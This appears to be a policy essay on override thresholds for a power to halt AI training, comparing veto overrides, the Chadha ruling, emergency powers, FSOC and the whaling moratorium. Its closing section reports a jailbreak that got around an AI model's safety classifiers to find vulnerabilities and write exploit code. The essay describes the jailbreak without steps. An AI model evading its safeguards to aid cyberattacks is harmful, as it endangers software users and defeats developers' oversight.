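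The 2026 votes should be read with caution because the bills were low-profile, and members often pass such bills without looking at them closely. A veto can also change minds for good reasons. When Lincoln vetoed a bill on army medical officers in 1862, the Senate reconsidered it the same day, and all 37 senators who voted sided with him. Even so, the 2026 votes suggest that an override depends on more than how widely legislators support a bill, since many of them were also deciding whether to oppose the president. Members of an AI panel who needed the official's goodwill, for reappointment or for their next job, would be in a similar position.

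### Bargaining before anyone votes

In the river example, Congress might pass the bill for 37 straight away, and the president could sign it, knowing that Congress would override a veto. The official statistics would show no veto or override, even though the veto power had cut the increase from 20 to 7.

Wilson predicted something like this in June 1787, when he said that the veto's "silent operation" would keep the legislature from passing laws it expected the executive to defeat. According to the House Clerk's history of vetoes, a threat can also change a bill long before it reaches the president. Charles Cameron, another political scientist, studies this as a form of bargaining. If Congress knew exactly what a president would accept, there would be few reasons for a veto, but it has to guess. A president may veto a first version to show that the threat was serious and to get a better second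 version, even if the first was slightly better than no bill.

The Congressional Research Service compared George W. Bush's and Barack Obama's vetoes with their veto threats in Statements of Administration Policy, the documents in which the White House gives Congress its position on pending bills. Each president vetoed 12 bills in eight years. Bush's threats increased slowly over his first three Congresses, from 2001 to 2007, when he vetoed just one bill. They rose sharply in his last two years, when Democrats controlled both chambers and he vetoed the other eleven. Obama's threats rose in every Congress, yet he vetoed nothing between 2011 and 2014.

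Presidents threaten vetoes much more steadily than they issue them, but it is hard to say how many of those threats worked. During Obama's four years without a veto, Democrats controlled the Senate and could stop Republican bills from the House before they reached him. A bill that died there might have died without any threat. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing the text of threatened bills before and after the threat, and even that would miss the concessions some legislators made before any threat.

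A pause power would probably work in the same way. A developer who expects a halt might add safety tests or delay a risky stage of training, in which case the records would show no halt. This influence could be the most useful effect of the power, or the most harmful if developers abandon valuable work because they cannot tell what the official will object to. An override would not help with abandoned work, because there would be no halt to override.

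Franklin's account of the governors also suggests that an official may use a veto to bargain. An official who could stop a very expensive training run could demand things unrelated to its dangers, such as cheap access to the model or a data center in a particular region. The developer might well agree, since even a successful override takes time. Narrow legal grounds for a halt would make such demands harder to justify, and so would requiring the official to publish any conditions agreed with the developer.

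### Two vetoes in 1866

In early 1866, Congress and President Andrew Johnson fought over how to protect people who had just been freed from slavery. On 19 February, Johnson vetoed a bill on the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that helped them. The next day, the Senate voted 30 to 18 in favor of overriding the veto. An override needed two-thirds of the 48 senators voting, or 32, so the veto stood.

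On 27 March, Johnson vetoed the Civil Rights Act, which made nearly everyone born in the country a citizen, whatever their race, and gave citizens equal rights to own property, make contracts and go to court. When the Senate voted on 6 April, 48 senators again took part, but this time 33 voted to override, one more than necessary. The House voted to override on 9 April by 122 to 41, well above the 109 votes it needed, and the bill became law.

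The override worked here much as its designers might have hoped. A determined president tried to block an important law, and a large majority enacted it in thirteen days. But the margin was a single senator, and the states that had seceded had no seats in Congress at the time. The two-thirds rule counted only the members who were there to vote. If the senators from those states had been present, the override would almost certainly have failed.

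The override for the Freedmen's Bureau took longer. Congress passed another bill for it that summer, and when Johnson vetoed that one on 16 July, both chambers overrode him the same day. By then, nearly five months had passed since the first veto. If a panel's override fell two votes short, a training run could be delayed just as long, even if the panel eventually changed its mind.

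## When Congress wants to undo an executive order, the two-thirds rule changes sides

A presidential veto blocks a bill that Congress has passed. If an agency halted an AI training run, Congress would instead be trying to undo an order already in effect. For about fifty years, Congress could often cancel an executive action by a simple majority, using a power it had reserved in the law that authorized the action. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 1983. Since then, undoing an order that the president supports has usually taken a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

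### The legislative veto and the Chadha case

This reserved power was called the legislative veto. In 1929, President Herbert Hoover asked for authority to reorganize the government and suggested that Congress keep a way to revise his decisions. Congress agreed in 1932 and later used the same device in other laws. Some laws let either chamber cancel an action and others required both, but the president could not veto the cancellation. Presidents submitted 115 reorganization plans, and Congress rejected 23. By 1983, nearly 200 laws contained a legislative veto, according to Justice Byron White's dissent in the Supreme Court case *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

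Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States from Kenya on a student visa and stayed after it expired in 1972. Two years later, an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he had lived in the country for over seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. The law gave either chamber of Congress until the end of its next session to cancel the suspension. The House did so on 16 December 1975, three days before the deadline. Its resolution named six of the 340 people whose cases a committee had reviewed. Members passed it without a printed copy, debate or a recorded vote.

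Chadha challenged the law, and the immigration service took his side, which left the House and Senate to defend it. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, ruled against them. Under Article I, section 7 of the Constitution, a bill can become law only if both chambers pass it and the president has a chance to veto it. Burger held that the House had in effect made law, because its vote changed the rights of people outside Congress. The attorney general had let Chadha stay, but after the vote he had to deport him. Without the legislative veto, Congress could have forced that result only by passing a law, if at all. Once Congress had given the attorney general the power to decide, it had to accept his decisions until it changed the law.

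Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought the House had acted as a court when it decided that a particular person failed a legal test, and that it had done so without giving him a hearing or a lawyer. A halt is also a decision about one party. If an agency cleared a company's training run and one chamber voted to stop it anyway, the company would be in much the same position as Chadha.

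White thought the ruling left Congress with two bad choices. It could try to write laws detailed enough for every situation or hand over power without keeping a check on it. Agencies already made rules with the force of law without a vote in Congress, so he saw no reason why Congress could not reserve a veto over those rules. He also argued that the legislative veto kept the Constitution's balance, because Chadha was deportable under existing law and changing his status took the agreement of the attorney general, the House and the Senate.

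White's argument fits a training run well. The run is lawful until the agency stops it, so a legislative veto would only restore that status. Congress also cannot list every danger a new model might pose. Burger replied that Congress cannot approve an executive proposal by staying silent, because the Constitution requires an actual vote. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026) shows that the idea still has supporters, but Burger's view remains the law.

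### From a majority to two-thirds

Suppose an agency under the president halts a training run, and most members of Congress think it has made a mistake. To reverse the decision, they have to pass a joint resolution, which goes to the president like a bill. The president supports the agency and vetoes the resolution. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to keep the run stopped. Under a one-chamber legislative veto, either 218 representatives or 51 senators could have restarted it on their own.

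This resembles the template of a halt with a two-thirds override, except that the developer's supporters have to win in both the House and the Senate, and the vote has no deadline. The threshold matters only while the president wants the halt to continue, because a president who changes his mind can usually have the agency lift it. If the president refuses to stop a dangerous run, Congress needs the same two-thirds to force a halt over his veto, so the rule makes the president's decision hard to reverse whether or not it is the cautious one.

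The law review article *Delegation Running Ratchet* calls this the "retrieval problem". Congress can give a president power by a bare majority but will probably need a supermajority to take it back. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the problem in February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a Supreme Court case about tariffs. According to *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Amar, 2026), Gorsuch's point is that the president who receives the power can also veto a bill to take it back. If Congress wants an override for a pause power, it should put one in the original law, because a president who likes the power could veto a later bill to add one.

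Lawfare, a legal publication, replies that Congress has other ways to resist a president. Gorsuch himself mentioned Congress's control over spending, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). For example, Congress could refuse to fund the agency's enforcement work. But the president can veto a spending bill too, and the training run could finish before the next one comes up.

### The border emergency of 2019

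The National Emergencies Act shows the practical effect of the change from a majority to two-thirds. Declaring a national emergency lets a president use powers that other laws grant only during emergencies. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee set out to study the one emergency it thought was still in force and found four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The 1976 act let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass by majority and the president does not sign. Under the act's deadlines, a committee in each chamber has 15 days to report the resolution and the full chamber has three more to vote, so the two chambers together can take 36 days.

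After *Chadha*, Congress could no longer end a national emergency by concurrent resolution, and in 1985 it substituted a joint resolution. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, said it made little practical difference because Congress and a president who disagreed would reach an impasse either way. But an impasse now leaves the emergency in place, while under the 1976 rule a majority could end it anyway. Testimony published as the Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* describes the changes after *Chadha* as a significant shift of power to the executive.

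President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border on 15 February 2019, giving the Defense Department additional authority there. Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency.

| Resolution to end an emergency | House | Senate | President | Override vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, February–March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Vetoed | House, 248–181 (38 short) |
| Border, September–October 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Vetoed | Senate, 53–36 (7 short) |
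| Covid-19, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Signed | None needed |

Under the 1976 rule, the border emergency would have ended on 14 March 2019, after 27 days, but it survived both votes. The Covid-19 resolution became law because President Joe Biden signed it. None of the other 15 such resolutions had become law by February 2025, though not all of them failed because of vetoes. In July 2023, for instance, the House rejected five resolutions on older emergencies, none of which got more than 30 votes.

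A majority in either chamber can also suspend the act's statutory deadlines, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. The House did this in 2019 for any further resolutions on the border emergency, and again in 2021 for those on Covid-19. An AI panel created by law would not have this power over its own deadlines.

### Tariffs and Iran, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Trump declared emergencies under a 1977 law on international economic powers and used them to impose tariffs. In April, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*. A measure against his worldwide tariffs failed that month in a 49 to 49 tie (Michigan Public, 2025).

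In October, the Senate voted 52 to 48 to end the emergency tariffs on Brazil (The Washington Times, 2025). It then voted 50 to 46 to end those on Canada (Office of Senator Kaine, *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*) and passed a resolution against the worldwide tariffs. None of these votes took effect, because the House had adopted a rule that barred its members from voting on the tariffs.

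That rule expired in February 2026, and three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat an extension. On 11 February, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency. An override with the same members voting would have needed 287 votes, 68 more than the resolution received.

Some Republicans who disliked the tariffs still voted to keep them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They expected a veto and saw little reason to anger Trump for a resolution that would fail anyway. The expected veto probably reduced support for the resolution. An expected veto could also increase support, since members who know that an order will survive can safely vote against the order. Such votes are a poor guide to what a majority would do if its decision were final.

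A resolution passed without the president's signature can still embarrass him. In June 2026, both chambers adopted a resolution directing Trump to remove US forces from hostilities against Iran, with the Senate voting 50 to 48. It lacked the force of law, according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), and the White House said the fighting had already ended with a ceasefire in April. Trump called the vote "meaningless", according to the South China Morning Post's *Rebuking Trump, US Senate joins House in vote to end Iran war* (2026). The War Powers Resolution of 1973 still contains a provision for Congress to order troops home by concurrent resolution, but the House manual on govinfo says to read it in light of *Chadha*.

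### A halt that lapses unless Congress approves it

Congress could avoid the two-thirds problem by making every halt lapse unless it passed a law to extend it. A majority in either chamber could then end a halt by rejecting the extension or doing nothing, and the president could not use a veto to stop them. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would apply a similar rule to national emergencies after 30 days. A June 2026 version, *ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Representative Roy, 2026), also requires a joint resolution to renew an emergency.

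The legal objection is that this looks like a legislative veto, because one chamber can end an executive action by refusing to approve it. But the halt would end on a date set by the original law, and the chamber's refusal would not change anyone's rights. Burger's opinion expressly allows Congress to put time limits on the powers it grants, and quotes Madison's 1787 prediction about doubtful laws. It also allows reporting requirements, such as the notice to Congress in the FRONTIER Act, although that notice would not by itself lift a halt.

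The practical objection is more serious, because a justified halt would end if Congress were too busy or too divided to extend it. Congress adopted a similar rule in 1948, requiring its own approval before the government could cancel a deportation, and a House committee soon called the arrangement "not workable". Halts would be far rarer than deportation cases, so the workload should be manageable. But ending a Senate debate often takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could let a halt lapse by keeping the debate open. The law would have to guarantee a majority vote by a deadline, and if it copied the steps in the National Emergencies Act, thirty days might not be enough to complete them.

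### A panel inside the executive branch

Congress could instead give the override to a panel of officials. White pointed out that, by Burger's reasoning, Congress could have given a veto over suspended deportations to an independent agency, though not to itself. A panel that lifted halts by a two-thirds vote would be applying a law Congress had already passed, so it would not need to send each decision to the president. Some of its members might come from outside government. White cited an earlier case in which the Court let farmers vote on whether restrictions on selling their crops should take effect.

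The president's control of the executive branch is a harder legal problem. If the president can dismiss the panel's members, he can replace those who vote to restart a run. If the law protects them from dismissal, he can argue that this protection takes away his constitutional authority over officials who carry out the law. The Court accepted limits on dismissal for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935 but has been less willing to do so since. Congress could not avoid the problem by appointing the members itself, because that would interfere with the president's power to appoint officials.

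Supporters of a panel could reply that the power to halt a private company's training run would come from Congress, which could make each halt subject to the panel's vote. White made a similar argument about deportations, where the attorney general had only the power that Congress had given him. This argument is a good defense of having a panel, but a weaker defense of protecting its members from being fired. Without that protection, a two-thirds vote would do little to stop a president who was determined to keep a halt in place.

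### A court

A court can cancel an unlawful halt without a vote in Congress, and the president cannot veto its ruling. On 20 February 2026, nine days after the House vote on Canada, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the 1977 law did not authorize Trump's tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The ruling came ten months after the Senate first voted against the Canada tariffs, and almost no training run lasts that long. Courts can act sooner by issuing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before the final ruling, as a trial court did for two small businesses in the tariff litigation. Such an order could matter more than the final judgment to a developer with idle chips.

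The main legal objection is that judges decide whether an order is lawful, not whether it is wise. If the law lets an agency halt any run it considers dangerous, a mistaken halt may still be legal. Narrow grounds for a halt, like those Gerry wanted for the governor's veto, would reduce this problem, especially if the agency also had to show its evidence. Gorsuch's argument also gives judges a reason to doubt that a vague law grants a sweeping power, because Congress would struggle to take the power back. Another Lawfare article discusses how that argument might apply to civilian export controls.

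Courts are also better at correcting halts than at correcting decisions to lift them. Burger noted that nobody had the right to appeal when the attorney general let Chadha stay, because Chadha had won. Similarly, a developer could sue over a halt, but people who feared the model might have no right to challenge the agency's decision to lift the halt too early.

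## Two supermajority rules outside legislatures: US financial regulation and the whaling moratorium

Congress has given a panel of officials the power to cancel a regulator's consumer finance rules by a two-thirds vote, but the panel has never canceled one. The International Whaling Commission, an organization of 89 governments, can end its worldwide pause on commercial whaling by a three-quarters vote. Its members promised to review the pause by 1990, and it is still in force. Both votes would remove an existing restriction, so they are closer to overriding a halt on AI training than a vote to override the veto of a bill is.

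### How the Council can cancel a Bureau rule

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, created both bodies in the first case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes rules to protect borrowers and other customers. The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings together the heads of the financial regulators to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. Section 1023 of the act lets the Council set aside a Bureau rule, which makes the rule unenforceable.

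Only an agency represented on the Council, not a bank, can ask for this. The agency must first have tried in good faith to settle its concerns with the Bureau, and it has ten days to file a petition after the Bureau publishes the rule. The Council then has 45 days to decide, or up to 90 if it suspends the rule. If it misses the deadline, the petition fails and the rule stands.

To block a rule, the Council must find that it would endanger the safety and soundness of the US banking system or the stability of the financial system. Members can vote against the rule only after their own agencies have considered the evidence and officially reached the same conclusion.

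Setting a rule aside takes two-thirds of the members then serving, so an absence counts against the petition, whereas in the House an absence makes an override easier. A full Council has ten voting members, so a petition needs seven votes. One member is the Bureau's own director, and if the director defends the rule, the petition needs seven of the other nine votes, or 78 percent. An AI panel would have the same problem if the official who ordered a halt had a seat on it. On a panel of nine, lifting the halt would then take six of the other eight votes.

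The statute is unclear about who can suspend a rule while the Council considers it. One paragraph lets the chair, the Treasury Secretary, do so at any member agency's request, but another requires a two-thirds vote for any decision to "issue a stay". A law on AI halts would need to specify who can suspend a halt during review, because a suspension would let a training run continue for weeks and perhaps finish.

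Courts can review a decision to set a rule aside. If an AI law provided for similar review, people who feared a model would have a better chance of challenging a panel's decision to lift a halt, although they would still have to show that the decision harmed them.

The Bureau corresponds to the regulator that orders a halt, its rule to the halt, and the Council to the panel. But a Bureau rule usually takes effect some time after publication, so the Council can often vote before anyone has to comply, whereas a halt would stop the training run immediately. The Council's legal test is whether the restriction itself is dangerous, which also transfers badly. A panel using that test could lift a halt that endangered national security, for example, but not one that rested on a faulty evaluation of the model.

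### The petition that nobody filed

By November 2025, the Council had never voted on a Bureau rule, let alone suspended or canceled one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). Section 1023 also requires the Council to write procedures for petitions. The Council has apparently never done so, as all the rules it has issued since 2010 concern other matters.

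The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, came close to filing a petition in July 2017. The Bureau had finished a rule that largely banned mandatory arbitration clauses, which make customers settle disputes with a bank privately instead of in court. The OCC's acting head, Keith Noreika, said the rule might threaten the banks' safety but offered no evidence, according to American Banker's *It's OCC vs. CFPB in tug of war over arbitration rule*. Richard Cordray, the Bureau's director, rejected the claim. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Protection Bureau Vows to Defend Mandatory Arbitration Ban* (2017) reports that Cordray also accused the OCC of failing the good-faith requirement. The OCC had raised no such concern in meetings over three years, and had said on 26 June that it had no comments.

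On 17 July, Noreika asked Cordray to delay publication until OCC staff had studied the Bureau's data. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Acting Comptroller asks Director Cordray to delay publication of CFPB final arbitration* (2017) links this request to the ten-day limit, which starts when the Bureau publishes the rule. Cordray published the rule two days later. On 31 July, Noreika announced in the OCC's *Statement by the Acting Comptroller of the Currency* (2017) that he would not file a petition. He said his staff could not finish their review in time and Congress might repeal the rule anyway.

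The Bureau therefore controlled both when the deadline started and when its critics saw the evidence. An official who halts a training run would have the same advantage if a developer had to appeal within ten days. The deadline would be fairer if it started when the official handed over the test results.

A petition would probably have failed. Four of the Council's ten voting members, including Cordray, were Democrats who had taken office under President Barack Obama, and four votes were enough to save the rule. Congress repealed the rule that autumn under the Congressional Review Act, which lets majorities in both chambers cancel a recent rule if the president signs. It used the same act against a Bureau rule on digital payments in May 2025 (Federalist Society, *A Constitutional Crisis Narrowly Averted*). Presidents also need the Council less now. The Congressional Research Service (2026)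 notes that, because of a Supreme Court ruling, the president can dismiss the Bureau's director at will.

### A needed check or an empty one

House Republicans had predicted that the Council would never use its power. Shelley Moore Capito said in a debate that the standard was so high that "in reality, it will never happen" (Congressional Record, *Consumer Financial Protection Safety and Soundness Improvement Act of 2011*, 2011). The bill under debate would have let a majority of the members other than the Bureau's director cancel a rule, which on a full Council meant five votes out of nine. It would also have removed the 45-day limit and relaxed the legal test. The House Financial Services Committee argued in its *Consumer Financial Protection Safety and Soundness Improvement Act of 2011* (2011) that under the existing test, a rule could ruin small banks and still survive because the wider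 system was safe.

Democrats on the committee replied that bank regulators had neglected consumers before the crisis, and that a majority vote would put those regulators back in charge. Maxine Waters proposed keeping the two-thirds threshold for rules that mainly protected members of the armed services, and made a similar proposal for older people. The committee rejected each proposal by 32 votes to 25. The bill passed the House but died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB1315* (2011). In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the Council's power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)*.

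The Democrats' argument is strongest where a panel's members have other priorities. If an AI panel's members came from departments responsible for economic growth and defense, they would always have a reason to restart training runs, and a high threshold would partly offset it. A high threshold would be less necessary for a panel of independent experts.

It is hard to tell how much the two-thirds threshold mattered. The 2011 bill lowered the threshold, but the Congressional Budget Office expected that it would not significantly change how many rules came to a vote. The Bureau may have softened some rules to avoid a petition, or written none that endangered the banking system. An unused override on an AI panel would be as hard to interpret as the low override rate in Congress.

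### Restrictions on single firms

The Council has reached two-thirds on other questions. It can designate a nonbank financial firm as important to the whole financial system, which places the firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Designating or releasing a firm takes the votes of two-thirds of the Council, including the Treasury Secretary. A designation resembles a training halt more closely than a Bureau rule does, because it restricts one company.

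| Firm | Designated | Released | Released by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court |

The Council must reconsider each designation at least once a year, but it took three to five years to release the three firms whose designations it lifted. MetLife sued and was released in fifteen months. Both routes would be too slow for a halted training run, although the Council had less reason to hurry because the Federal Reserve never finalized the stricter standards for these firms.

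GE Capital gave the Council a good reason to release it by selling $272 billion of assets and cutting its short-term borrowing by 86 percent. Prudential, however, had grown since its designation, and the Council blacked out much of the evidence for releasing it, so outsiders could not easily judge the decision. The Congressional Research Service warns that new members may reverse their predecessors' designations even when the firm has not changed. An AI panel could reduce that risk by stating at the outset what a developer must fix and publishing as much of the evidence as security allows.

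The rule also requires the Treasury Secretary's vote, which gives one person an absolute veto over releasing a firm. If an AI panel copied this rule, eight of nine members could vote to restart a training run and still lose.

### A pause with a review date but no end date

The whaling commission sets catch limits in a document called the Schedule. The 1946 convention, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), requires a simple majority for most of the commission's decisions but three-quarters of the members voting to change the Schedule. In 1982 the members voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The motion needed 24 votes and passed 25 to 7, with five abstentions.

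The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* added a new paragraph that committed the Commission to keep the decision under review, using the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, the Commission would assess the decision's effects on whale stocks and consider other catch limits. But the paragraph included no rule for what would happen if the members failed to agree, so the limits stay at zero until a three-quarters vote changes them. If all 89 current members voted, 67 would have to support lifting the pause, and 23 could block it.

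George Mason warned in 1787 that a high threshold can protect a bad law from repeal. The whaling moratorium at least won three-quarters of the votes before it gained that protection, whereas a halt on AI training would gain similar protection from one official's order. The rules could instead require a panel to confirm each halt by a simple majority within a few days, with the two-thirds rule protecting only confirmed halts.

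By the early 1990s the Commission's scientists had done much of the work that the review required and had developed a cautious method for calculating catch limits. When the Commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, the chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned. The Commission accepted it the following year but wanted a system of inspection before any hunting resumed, and the members never agreed on one. Some governments also opposed whaling on moral grounds, which did not depend on the size of whale stocks. Similarly, a developer might fix the fault that led to a halt and then find that some panel members had other objections.

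### The attempts to lift it

| Year | Proposal | For–against | Share in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set commercial catch limits at zero | 25–7 | 78% | Adopted |
| 2006 | Declare the pause no longer necessary | 33–32 | 51% | Adopted, without legal force |
| 2018 | Japan's plan to allow some commercial whaling | 27–41 | 40% | Rejected |
| 2018 | Create a South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 39–25 | 61% | Rejected |

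The 2006 declaration needed only a simple majority because it did not change the Schedule. Its passage suggests that the three-quarters rule may have saved the moratorium that year, though some members might have voted differently if the result had been binding. In 2018 the rule did not affect the outcome, because most members opposed Japan's plan. The moratorium has therefore lasted partly because of the three-quarters rule and partly because many governments still want it.

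In 2010 the International Whaling Commission considered a compromise that would have allowed limited commercial catches for ten years under closer supervision. Conservationists objected, as did the California Coastal Commission, a state agency, in its *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010). The talks ended without a vote.

The latest attempt to open a path back to commercial whaling came in Hobart, Australia, in the autumn of 2026, when Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). The same meeting again failed to create the South Atlantic sanctuary, which supporters have sought since the 1990s, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). The three-quarters rule thus obstructs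 new protections as well as new hunting. An AI panel with a high threshold for every decision might likewise struggle to add safety conditions to a training run.

### How the whaling countries got out

The convention lets a government exempt itself from a change to the Schedule by objecting in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the pause, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan did so in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs, so the pause does not bind them, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

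Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in 1982. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it. The other members accepted its return by a single vote.

Japan kept hunting whales under a provision for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic program did not qualify. After the Commission rejected its plan in 2018, Japan announced that it would leave, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019. An AI halt with an exception for safety research would invite similar disputes about what counts as research.

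Kämmerer (2026), in *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*, notes that three countries still hunt whales commercially. Japan's departure from the commission did not completely defeat the moratorium, because Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left and at first caught fewer whales in total than it had under its research permits. A company cannot exempt itself from a national law as Japan did from the moratorium, but a country could refuse to join an international pause on training, and rival developers there could continue.

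### The case for a pause that lasts

Conservation groups approve of how long the pause has lasted. Observers in Hobart praised the Commission for standing by it, and OceanCare's *IWC70* welcomed the ban's survival. Many whales reproduce slowly, so a few years of excessive hunting can take decades to repair. The Commission had also set catch limits for decades while whale populations collapsed, and the Soviet Union secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than it reported. On this view, letting the pause lapse in 1990 would have returned whales to a system that had already failed, and a simple-majority rule would have allowed the pause to end after a few governments changed their minds.

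This is a good argument for keeping a restriction until somebody can verify that the danger has passed. It would apply to an AI halt if inspectors could not tell whether a developer had removed a dangerous capability. But whale populations can recover during a pause, while a halted model stays as it was. A single training run also loses its value much faster than a whaling industry does. After a few years, the saved checkpoint would be too outdated to be worth training further, even if the panel eventually had enough votes to lift the halt.

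## June 2026: the US government forces two Anthropic models off the market

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. No outside body could have lifted the order by a vote. The models came back on 1 July, after the company and the department negotiated a settlement.

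### The order

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national, including its own employees,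 could use either model anywhere in the world. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology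 essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick also gave that risk as his reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not say what those services might use the models for.

The regulation applies to certain countries, but the order covered all foreigners, including Canadians. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives only the model's answers. BIS had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the department could reply that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains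 another model on the first model's answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

### What officials asked for and what they got

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export law only when the company refused.

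Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, describes a much smaller problem. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all frontier model releases. It still obeyed the order and agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

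Anthropic's technical staff met officials on 15 June, and the talks became daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos again. In his letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he credited "significant progress" in the talks. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for future releases. It also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and offered officials earlier access to new models, along with computing power to test them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose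 the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

Anthropic's concessions all concerned security, so they are easier to defend than the tax exemption that Franklin's colonial governor extracted. But the company made them while its best products were off the market, and the exact terms remain secret.

### Was the halt justified?

The government had good reason to worry about the model. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so a serious jailbreak could have given that skill to anyone with an account. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had little reason to invent a problem. If officials believed the company had refused to act, waiting a weekend for more tests would have risked a cyberattack.

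The critics' strongest argument is that withdrawing Fable barely hindered attackers. When Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. These are the company's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The Commerce Department's own testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Fable's safeguards from before and after the order and, according to Anthropic, considered both sets extraordinarily strong.

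Critics also argued that Anthropic could not do what officials wanted. According to TokenFeed's *The Anthropic Shutdown Was Never About a Jailbreak*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris concluded that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. A defender trying to repair a program and an attacker trying to break into it both start by asking where its flaws are. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching.

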